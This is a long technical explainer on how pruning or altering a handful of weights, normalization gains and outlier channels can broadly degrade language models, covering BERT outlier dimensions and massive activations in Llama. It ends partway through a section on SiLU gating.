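# How changing very few parameters can cause broad damage to a neural network

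## What it means to change few parameters

A neural network turns an input into an output through long sequences of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, or weights, are the stored numbers used in this arithmetic, and training sets their values. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of them. After training, engineers may delete weights to make the model smaller, change them to correct single facts, or train the model a little further. Faulty computer memory can also change a weight accidentally. The resulting harm depends only loosely on how many weights change.

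In Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, the number of weights changed is only loosely related to the damage. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods that each deleted 30% of the weights in the model's main matrices, without retraining. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.68 to between 5.82 and 6.02. When the methods deleted half of these weights, more than three billion, it rose to between 6.78 and 7.49. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight of the same model to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the model wrote gibberish.

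### How much deletion a model tolerates

Engineers call the deliberate deletion of weights pruning. Its results depend heavily on which weights go. The oldest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest numbers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule named Wanda that also takes account of the input each weight receives. It scores the weight in row i and column j of a matrix as

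S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across a sample of text. Take an output that adds up two products, 0.1 × 100 and 1 × 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight 0.1 and loses 10 from the sum, while Wanda deletes the weight 1 and loses 1. Wanda also compares weights only within a row, so that every output loses the same share of its inputs. On Llama-7B at 50% deletion, Sadalski and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.26 for Wanda and 17.26 for magnitude pruning.

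Larger models have tolerated more deletion. In the 2023 experiments, Wanda removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-70B, and mean accuracy on seven tasks went from 67.08% to 67.03%; the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lost almost six points. *D²Prune* (2026) reports that a half-pruned LLaMA-2-70B beat the original on such tasks. Newer small models have tolerated less. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost about 43% of its weights and fell from 77.4% to 56.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) applied Wanda to the base version of that model under a stricter pattern, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights, and perplexity rose from 6.51 to 11.33. Deleting 30% of the weights therefore does little harm to Llama-7B, but deleting 50% does more harm than that to many models of similar size.

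The tolerance for deletion ends abruptly past some point. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B pruned with Wanda has a perplexity of 6.92 at 50% deletion, 10.79 at 60%, 77 at 70% and 2,226 at 80%. The paper's own method, which prunes in stages and adapts the model along the way, keeps perplexity to 14.17 at 80%, so the collapse is specific to one-shot deletion with Wanda and does not show a fixed limit on how many weights a model needs.

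Deleting the same small number of parameters can have very different effects, depending on which ones are deleted. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) deleted 5.5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on competition mathematics problems. Removing two whole layers lowered the share of correct answers from 0.578 to 0.133. Removing the same number of scattered weights with the pruning method Wanda gave 0.610, which is too close to the original score to count as an improvement.

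### A token's path through a transformer

To see why position matters so much, it helps to follow one token (a word or piece of a word) through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The version described here is the one used in Meta's Llama family, and it has strongly influenced other open models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

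The model first looks up the token in an embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The token's vector is the starting value of its residual stream, the running total to which all later stages add their results. Each coordinate of the residual stream is called a channel.

The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, 64 in Llama 2 7B, where attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks. Every block follows the same formula:

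h' = h + F(norm(h)).

Here h is the token's vector before the block, F is the block's computation, and h' is the vector afterwards. This design is called "pre-norm" because it normalizes the block's input. Since each block only adds to h, whatever an early block adds to a channel stays there until a later block cancels it.

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard size. In Llama it is RMSNorm, which divides h by its length, multiplies by the square root of the number of channels, and then multiplies each channel by a learned number called the gain. Some other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. In both, one very large channel makes the divisor large, which shrinks all the other channels.

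An attention block lets tokens exchange information. Each of its parallel units, or heads, multiplies each token's normalized vector by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The head then scores a token's query against the key of that token and each earlier one by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and summing. It divides the scores by the square root of the head's dimension and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The results are called attention weights, but they are not parameters, because the model computes them afresh for each input. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by the attention weights, and another matrix maps the outputs of all heads back into the residual stream.

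A feed-forward block works on each token separately:

F(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) * (W_up x)).

The vector x is the normalized input. The matrices W_gate and W_up each map x to a longer vector, usually three or four times as long. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The star means entry-by-entry multiplication. W_down, the down-projection, maps the product back to the width of the residual stream. Its entry in row k and column i determines how strongly intermediate value i contributes to channel k.

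After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so an early mistake becomes part of the later input.

A weight inside a block is used in the computation for every token of every text, whereas a row of the embedding table is used only when its token occurs. Changing a single weight inside a block can therefore cause broad damage, although most weights contribute too little to matter.

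### Reading the scores

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 5.68 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 5.68 tokens. Guessing uniformly over Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, and a model that is confidently wrong can have an even higher one. Perplexity depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so the useful comparison is between a changed model and its original.

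Accuracy on multiple-choice tests should be compared with the score from blind guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two. Sadalski and colleagues used seven tasks that mix the two kinds, so guessing would average about 36%. Llama-7B scored 60.4% before pruning. With half its weights removed, it scored about 54 to 56% under every method except magnitude pruning, losing roughly a fifth of its margin over chance. Magnitude pruning reduced its score to 48.2%, leaving about half the margin.

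Perplexity and benchmark accuracy can disagree. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) describes a pruning method that had the highest benchmark accuracy at 90% and 99% deletion, even though its perplexity was infinite and its accuracy came from guessing. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag deleted two weights from the open model OLMo-7B. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-choice science test, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still well above chance. The test only requires a model to rank four given answers, which is easier than writing text.

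KL divergence measures how much the changed model's predictions differ from the original's. At each position, it takes the logarithm of each token's original probability divided by its new probability, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the changed model assigns little probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

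### What studies count

Changing "few parameters" can mean changing quite different numbers of weights. The simplest unit is a single weight, which is one number in a matrix. A row of a matrix holds all the weights that feed one output, which is 4,096 weights in a matrix that takes the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter Llama as input. Masking a neuron, which means forcing its output to zero, removes the effect of that whole row. Masking one intermediate neuron in the feed-forward block removes the effect of one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down, a total of 12,288 weights.

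An attention head is larger still. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares removing heads chosen by a learned procedure with removing the same number of heads chosen at random, using five random draws per model. It finds that here too, which heads are removed matters as much as how many.

Activations, unlike parameters, are numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. Setting an activation to zero changes no stored weight, and the intervention ends with the run.

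The largest confusion arises in training, where the number of parameters that a procedure adjusts can differ enormously from the number of weights that end up different. Suppose that a training method leaves a 3 × 3 matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of a column b = (1, 2, −1) and a row a = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2):

```
           0.1   0.3   0.2
b a   =    0.2   0.6   0.4
          −0.1  −0.3  −0.2
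```

Every row of this update is a multiple of a, so the update has rank one. Training six numbers has changed all nine entries. If the method fixes b and a and trains only a factor that multiplies their product, one trained number changes all nine. The gap is wider for larger matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one update has 8,192 trained numbers and changes up to 16.8 million entries.

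LoRA, the most common method of this type, adds updates of low but slightly higher rank. Subramanian and colleagues used it to train 2.1 million numbers in OLMo-1B, or 0.16% of the model. The updates applied to four attention matrices in each of 16 layers. Each matrix has 4.2 million entries, so about 268 million entries changed, a fifth of the model. They also cite a method related to LoRA that succeeds with 13 trained parameters and still updates whole layers. By contrast, a procedure that trains 100 individual weights and freezes the rest changes at most 100 entries. Both approaches train few parameters, but only the second leaves nearly all of the stored model unchanged.

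### Kinds of change and broad damage

The damage depends on how a weight is changed as well as on which weight it is. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, so the change is only as large as the weight itself. Replacing it with another value can change it by any amount. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), multiplying one parameter of LLaMA-2-13B by ten raised perplexity to about 4,363. Bit errors, whether accidental or caused by an attack, also replace a weight's value. Computers store each weight as a short string of zeros and ones, and flipping one of these bits can change the value imperceptibly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on the bit's position in the string.

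In a deliberate edit, someone calculates new parameter values to produce a chosen behaviour, such as a different answer to one factual question. Gradient training changes the free parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on some training data. Neither method automatically protects the model's other behaviour.

Broad damage is a loss of quality across unrelated inputs and tasks, rather than the loss of one fact or skill. *SCALPEL* (2026) gives a clear example of the narrower loss. Its low-rank edits reduced common-sense reasoning in six models from different developers but barely changed the models' perplexity or overall capabilities. A test of common-sense reasoning alone could not have distinguished this from a general collapse. Evidence of broad damage therefore has to come from testing what the change did not target, ideally by measuring perplexity on ordinary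 text and performance on several unrelated tasks.

Broad damage can be uneven. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, removing 43% of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered its MMLU score by about a quarter but halved its accuracy on FreebaseQA, a test of factual recall, from 50.6% to 25.2%. Tasks that require long chains of reasoning can also be hit especially hard. Monjur and colleagues report that removing two layers from the same model eliminated more than three quarters of its correct answers in competition mathematics, while its score on GPQA, a four-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 0.588 to 0.421.

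## Normalization gains and biases

A language model normalizes every token's vector dozens of times. The gains and biases that scale and shift the normalized vectors are a tiny share of its parameters, but each one affects every token. In 2021, researchers showed that zeroing a few dozen of them can ruin a language model.

For channel j of a vector x with d channels, the two kinds of normalization are

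LayerNorm(x)_j = g_j · (x_j − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b_j

RMSNorm(x)_j = g_j · x_j / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance across the token's channels, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain g_j and the bias b_j are the same for every token. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm.

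### What one gain controls

In most current models, the normalized vector goes straight into one or more matrices. A matrix multiplies channel j by every entry of its column j, so one can move the gain into that column without changing any result. Suppose channel j has the normalized value 4 and the gain 0.5, and column j of the matrix is (3, −1). Applying the gain first gives 2, and the column then contributes 6 and −2 to the two outputs. Multiplying the column by the gain instead gives (1.5, −0.5), and 4 times this is again 6 and −2. For the whole vector,

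W(g * x̂) = (W · diag(g)) x̂,

where x̂ is the normalized vector before the gains, and diag(g) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Engineers rely on the same freedom when they compress models. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, describe a method named SmoothQuant that moves awkwardly large scales out of the activations and into the weights, so that 8-bit numbers can represent both.

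Changing one gain therefore has the same effect as rescaling a column of each matrix that reads the normalized vector. In Llama 2 7B, an attention block passes its normalized input to the query, key and value matrices, which have 4,096 rows each, so one gain scales 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. A feed-forward block passes its input to W_gate and W_up, which have 11,008 rows each, so one gain scales 22,016 weights. The model normalizes once before each of its 64 blocks and once before the output, with 4,096 gains each time. That makes 266,240 gains, or about 0.004% of the model's parameters.

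A column of 12,288 weights is only one part in 4,096 of the three matrices, so changing a randomly chosen gain should usually do little harm. The identity also shows that the number of changed entries depends partly on how the parameters are stored. Setting one attention gain to zero changes one stored number but has exactly the same effect on the outputs as setting the corresponding 12,288 weights to zero. Doubling the gain and halving those weights changes 12,289 stored numbers without changing any output.

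A bias b_j adds b_j times column j to the matrix's output for every token, whatever the input, so changing b_j shifts those outputs by a constant.

### Where the change spreads

The original transformer and BERT are post-norm models. They normalize the residual stream after adding the block's output:

h' = norm(h + F(h)).

The gain then acts on the residual stream itself. Setting a channel's gain and bias to zero erases the value accumulated in that channel, so the next block starts from zero there. This also changes the divisor in the next normalization, which rescales all the other channels. The next matrices can't fully absorb such a gain, because the normalized vector also bypasses them along the residual stream.

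In a pre-norm model, h' = h + F(norm(h)), the gain affects only what one block reads. The stream keeps its value in channel j, and other blocks can still use it. The change spreads only through what the block writes back, which may differ in every channel. Even zeroing the channel's gain in every block would not remove the channel from the divisors, since the division comes before the gain. (OLMo 2 normalizes a block's output just before adding it to the stream, so a gain there scales what the block writes to one channel.)

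In a pre-norm model, only the unembedding matrix uses the output of the final normalization. With RMSNorm and no output bias, multiplying all the final gains by a positive factor c multiplies every logit by c, which is equivalent to dividing the sampling temperature by c. If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Doubling the gains raises this to 98%, and halving them lowers it to 73%, but the order of the tokens never changes. Setting the same gains to zero makes every logit zero, so the model guesses uniformly. In Llama 2 7B, this change to 4,096 parameters results in a perplexity of 32,000.

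Uniform changes to the gains can do more harm lower in the network. Multiplying all the gains in the normalization layer before a Llama attention block by c multiplies both queries and keys by c, so the attention scores are multiplied by c². This makes the block's attention more concentrated or more evenly spread, and can change the direction of its output as well as the size.

The scale of the logits can still cause problems during training. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on more than 100 billion tokens without the usual penalty that keeps the final gains small. The logits grew until 16-bit rounding errors destabilized the runs. Most of the runs were able to continue from an earlier checkpoint with the logits computed in 32-bit precision.

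### Forty-eight parameters in BERT

Experiments on normalization parameters began with *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021), which examined six models of the BERT family. BERT, released by Google in 2018, predicts hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. The base version has 110 million parameters, 768 channels and 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, both followed by a LayerNorm. The experiments focused on the second LayerNorm, which produces the layer's output.

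To find unusual channels, the researchers computed the mean and standard deviation of the gains and of the biases in each layer. They selected a channel if both its gain and its bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. For BERT-large, they required only a third of the layers. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more data, they lowered the threshold to two standard deviations. In BERT-base, they found channels 308 and 381. Such channels later became known as outlier dimensions.

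Kovaleva and colleagues then set the gain and bias of these channels to zero in every layer. In BERT-base, this changes 24 parameters for one channel and 48 for both, or about 0.00004% of the model. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text with 15% of the tokens hidden. As a control, they zeroed the same number of parameters in randomly chosen ordinary channels and averaged the loss over 1,000 runs.

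| Model | Parameters zeroed | Original loss | Random channels | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

BERT-base's perplexity on the hidden tokens rose from about 10 to 93, and RoBERTa's from about 7 to 2,570. Zeroing only RoBERTa's most damaging channel, a change to 24 parameters, raised its loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Kovaleva and colleagues describe this as an almost fourfold rise, but in their own measurements only removing both channels raised the loss that much.

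In a sentence about the film *Ghostbusters*, the altered RoBERTa changed "comedy, action, and horror" to "comedy, dinner, and horror". It also garbled words that had not been masked. When two random channels were zeroed instead, the model predicted masked words almost as well as before.

Size alone does not explain which parameters matter. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the gain and bias wherever the gain was among the 24 largest in BERT-base, the loss rose only to 2.74. Doing the same for the 24 largest biases raised it to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the two outlier dimensions, channels 308 and 381. The bias comparison probably understates the role of size. It is not fully separate from the outlier experiment, because one of those two channels has the largest bias in layers 1, 7, 8 and 11. The gains show more clearly that an outlier is not always large. Channel 308 has unusually large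 gains in layers 8 to 11, up to 1.67 against a typical value of about 0.8, but channel 381 has the smallest gain of all 768 channels in layers 4 to 9.

The damage also depended on repeating the change across layers. Zeroing the two channels in only the first layer, or only the last, had little effect. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and including earlier layers raised it further. The same positions in the embedding table and the linear layers were unimportant. This fits the post-norm formula, because when a linear layer writes nothing to a channel, the residual stream still supplies a value there and the LayerNorm bias adds its constant.

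### Damage to other tasks and recovery

The harm extended beyond filling in hidden words. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base further on the GLUE tasks, a collection of language-understanding tests, and then zeroed the 48 parameters. The score fell by 44.1 points, from 88.8 to 44.7, on STS-B, a test of rating how similar two sentences are. It fell by 32.3 points on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and by 27.9 on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest drop on any task was 8.6 points. Removing a random pair of ordinary channels never lowered a score by more than 1.1 points on average.

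Removing channel 308 alone lowered the score by 23.4 points on STS-B but only 2.2 on CoLA, whereas removing channel 381 alone lowered it by 4.4 points on STS-B and 22.2 on CoLA. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the separate losses were 0.6 and 3.4 points, but removing both channels lowered the score by 20.8. Testing parameters one at a time can therefore miss most of the damage caused by removing them together.

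Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment over five separate fine-tuning runs in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* and got similar results. Removing the outlier channels lowered average MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random channels again made no difference. The damage varied more between runs on some other tasks. With the outlier channels removed, STS-B scores averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 15.3, so the original figure of 44 points is not a precise estimate.

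In a further control, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier parameters before training BERT-base on each task for four passes through the data. With both outlier dimensions removed, scores ended between 0.7 and 2.9 points below those of the intact model, an average loss of 1.5 points. The loss on CoLA was 2.9 points, compared with 32.3 when they zeroed the parameters after training, and the loss on STS-B was 1.6 points, compared with 44.1.

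Other parameters can thus take over most of what the outlier dimensions do for these tasks, if they are able to adjust. BERT fails when the 48 numbers are suddenly removed because the rest of the network developed with them in place and depends on them, not because they hold knowledge that exists nowhere else in the network. However, the evidence is limited to GLUE, and Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a randomly initialized BERT can learn those tasks fairly well. Recovery on GLUE therefore does not show that BERT would regain its full ability to predict words.

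In the same experiment, zeroing two channels raised the loss of ELECTRA's generator from 4.8 to 8.1 and that of XLNet from 5.2 to 8.4. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so the outputs of its layers don't come from a LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the parameters through which its feed-forward blocks write to one channel, about 185,000 in the 770-million-parameter version. The loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six channels multiplied perplexity by more than 300. They attribute the milder result to GPT-2's size, but the pre-norm design may also explain it, because the attention blocks still write to the channel. The GPT-2 intervention changed down-projection weights, so its result isn't direct evidence about gains.

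### Token frequency as a cause

Puccetti and colleagues investigated whether the very uneven frequencies of words could explain why training produces such channels. In BERT-base, the size of the activations in both outlier channels, 308 and 381, correlated with how often the token occurred in the training data. For channel 381, the correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the channel also did the most harm. The correlation for channel 308 was strong in the early layers, but removing it did the most harm in the late ones. Frequency therefore explains the importance of channel 381 better than that of channel 308.

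Puccetti and colleagues also found a link between the outlier dimensions and attention. BERT places a special token at the start of its input and others between segments, and many heads direct most of their attention to these very frequent tokens. In an example from the tenth layer, this pattern vanished when the outlier dimensions were removed. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with large values in those dimensions tended to receive more attention. Removing a few parameters could therefore disturb the output of many heads, although the correlation does not prove that this causes the drop in scores.

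A more direct test used three copies of the smaller BERT-medium, trained from the same starting values on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator after every sentence. This model scored 79.6% on MNLI, and removing its most damaging outlier dimension lowered the score to 66.9%. The second model's text had a separator only every 256 tokens, or about a tenth as many separators. The third model's text had a separator after every sentence, but rare tokens replaced half of all occurrences of common ones. This model scored 76.8%, and removing either of its outlier dimensions lowered the score by at most 2.4 points.

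The result for the third model supports the frequency explanation, since a flatter distribution almost eliminated the fragility. But replacing so many words also damages the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The second model complicates the role of separators, because its text had far fewer of them but removing a single outlier dimension still cut its accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model relied more heavily on this dimension because it had no second one. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed, since there was only one model for each kind of text.

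Outlier dimensions also occur outside language models. Removing two of them from a vision transformer lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9% but made almost no difference on a ten-class test. Puccetti and colleagues found none in a protein model or an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. This is consistent with the frequency explanation, but those models differ from BERT in many other ways.

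### Outlier dimensions in current decoders

Most current language models are pre-norm decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding text. In these models, the closest counterpart to the BERT experiment involves the final normalization. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for last-layer channels with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 passages. They found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models and set the activations in those channels to zero. Because the unembedding matrix is applied directly to these activations, this is equivalent to zeroing the channels' gains in the final normalization, and their biases where the model has them.

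In Llama 3 8B, removing 12 of the 4,096 channels reduced next-word accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing 38 channels reduced it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points in any model. However, OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B lost less than half a point without their outlier dimensions, so extreme values alone do not make a channel important.

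In most of these models, the outlier channels push the prediction towards common tokens such as "the" and "in", whatever the context. The other channels have to outweigh this push when a rarer word fits better. Removing the outlier channels from Llama 3 8B raised the number of different tokens it predicted over the test passages from 8,034 to 12,030. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT instead predicted common tokens more often after its outlier channels were removed. Token frequency matters in both cases, but not through a single mechanism. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the kind of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the disagreement.

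The gains only sometimes cause these extreme values. Of the 52 channels with unusual final gains in Pythia-12B, 16 were among the model's 36 outlier dimensions, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. In Llama 3 8B, the large values came from the last down-projection alone. Raman and colleagues found that learned gains increase the number of outlier channels after normalization.

Inside the network, the most extreme channels often have very small gains. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied channels whose values are large for almost every token in models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model they trained, most gains were close to 1, but the gain of one such channel was as low as 0.004. They argue that the channel mainly shrinks all the others by increasing the normalization divisor. If the channel's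 magnitude is 90% of the vector's length, the combined length of the remaining channels is only √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the vector's length. The tiny gain then keeps the outlier itself out of the block's computation.

The direction of a change therefore matters. With 2,048 channels, as in that model, an outlier with 90% of the vector's length has a normalized value of about 41. A gain of 0.004 reduces it to 0.16, so setting the gain to zero would remove very little. Raising the gain to the ordinary value of 1 would pass the full 41 to the block, almost a hundred times the typical value of the other channels. These figures are calculated rather than measured, since Qiu and colleagues trained modified designs and did not alter single gains in a finished model. They suggest why a search that only zeroes gains could miss the most dangerous ones.

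Llama 2 7B has similar exceptions. Srivastava and Kanan traced each channel's gains through its layers and found that about 99% of channels follow nearly the same curve, while the rest deviate strongly. Some of these exceptions have gains near zero in every layer, so they contribute little to any block's input. Others have larger gains before attention blocks and smaller ones before feed-forward blocks, or the reverse.

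A large gain does not reliably indicate that a channel is important. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and masked part of the first token's input to its attention blocks. When they masked the channels with the largest gains, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, rose from 80.3% to 81.0%. Masking random channels instead reduced it to 56.0%, and masking those with the largest activations reduced it to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. They reported the best masking rate for each test, so the small increase in accuracy may come from selection, but the differences from the other two methods are far too large for selection to explain.

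## How a few early weights create massive activations

The very large activations that Qwen3-4B depends on at its first token come from a single early feed-forward block. A few unusually large weights in that block turn a moderate input into an activation hundreds or thousands of times the usual size.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described and named the phenomenon. An activation is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median in the same layer. With a short prompt, the residual stream in the middle of Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. The largest measured 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The massive ones lie in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur only on the first token, in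 channels 2100 and 4743.

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the two largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of about 5.5% of those values. They appear suddenly, in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the fourth layer of Llama 2 13B (a layer is an attention block followed by a feed-forward block), so they can't result from slow accumulation over many layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found channels with fairly large values for many tokens, 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, but none of these channels carried massive activations.

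### The first token attends only to itself

The first token in a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the softmax over its single score gives an attention weight of 1, whatever the query and key. Each head then outputs the token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

F(x) = W_VO x.

Here x is the token's normalized vector, and W_VO is the sum, over all heads, of each head's output matrix times its value matrix. Later tokens cannot affect the result, so a given first token has the same residual stream in every text. This leaves the question of why different first tokens produce the same massive activations.

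Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the fixed matrices in the early layers push nearly any token towards one direction, which triggers the amplifier in a later block. They tested every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations, and the share was at least 98.4% in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. The tokens that didn't were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values. Tokens that produced massive activations at the first position rarely did so later in a text.

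Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned normalization gains, so they have unusually large values after normalization. In many early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, and the attention block processes it almost as if it were the first token.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasizes averaging. For a later token, each head averages the values of several tokens, which reduces their spread. For example, the average of 100 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. This averaging does not happen at the first token. Li and colleagues ran random tokens through Llama 2 7B and found that the spread of the attention output was by far the highest at the first position.

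Preventing the eleventh token, an ordinary one, from attending to earlier tokens gave it the same status. It became an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Multiplying the difference between its attention output and the average output by a large factor had the same effect, but multiplying the whole output by that factor did not.

The masking experiment fits both explanations, because a token that attends only to itself also passes through the fixed matrix W_VO. The scaling experiments show that a large attention output is not enough to create massive activations. Scaling the whole output enlarges the part shared by all tokens, which may keep the result away from the trigger direction. Both explanations fit an earlier finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that long runs of one repeated token produce massive activations. The average of identical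 values is the same value, so each repetition gets the same attention output as it would in the first position.

### The quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward block applies the SiLU function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result by the up matrix's output. Suppose that for an ordinary token, one row of each matrix gives 0.5. SiLU reduces the gate's value to 0.31, so the product is 0.16. If both rows give 10 for the first token, SiLU leaves the gate's value almost unchanged and the product is about 100. Making both values 20 times as large therefore makes the product more than 600 times as large. A down-projection entry of 2 then adds about 200 to its output channel.

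Sun, Canziani and colleagues turn this into a formula for Llama 2 7B. They found that for tokens with massive activations, SiLU changes the gate values little overall, so they replace it with the identity function. Let g_i and u_i be row i of the gate and up matrices. The output in channel k is then

y_k ≈ Σ_i W_down[k,i] · (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ U_k x, where U_k = Σ_i W_down[k,i] g_i u_iᵀ.

A number equals its own transpose, so replacing U_k with the symmetric matrix S_k = (U_k + U_kᵀ)/2 leaves the result unchanged. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or flips a vector. The stretching factors are its eigenvalues. If the unit eigenvectors are s_1, s_2 and so on, with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2 and so on, then

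xᵀ S_k x = λ_1 (s_1 · x)² + λ_2 (s_2 · x)² + …

In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others. Calling it λ and its eigenvector s leaves

y_k ≈ λ (s · x)² = λ · d · cos²θ,

where d is the number of channels and θ is the angle between x and s. The last step holds because s has length 1 and the normalized vector x has length √d, once the gains have been folded into the matrices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues print this last expression as λ√d cos θ, which omits the square. With 4,096 channels and a cosine of 0.5, the correct factor is 1,024, while the printed version gives 32. The slip does not affect their measurements.

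Normalization fixes the length of the input, so under the corrected formula the block separates tokens only by their direction. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d, so a token pointing in a random direction would receive about λ. With d = 4,096, a token with a cosine of 0.5 would receive 1,024 times as much.

The large eigenvalue comes from a few stored numbers. In the channels concerned, the down-projection has some exceptionally large entries, and the matching gate and up rows are nearly parallel. If a single intermediate value i dominates and its two rows are exactly parallel, U_k has only one nonzero eigenvalue:

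λ = ± W_down[k,i] · ‖g_i‖ · ‖u_i‖.

The sign is positive if the rows point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. In this case the eigenvalue is proportional to one weight, so setting that weight to zero stops the amplification for channel k.

The channels that spike have almost the same trigger direction s, so they rise together, in ratios set by their eigenvalues. Few tokens spike because most have almost no component along s.

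Li and colleagues found such an intermediate value, number 7890, in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. Its gate and up rows have exceptionally large norms. The first token's input points in a similar direction to the gate row and also has a very large dot product with the up row, while later tokens produce only small values. Most of the down-projection weights that carry this value back to the residual stream are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for channel 2533.

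### When the gate is not an identity

The formula depends on SiLU behaving almost like the identity function. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models by comparing the first token's gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and length ratio would both be 1.

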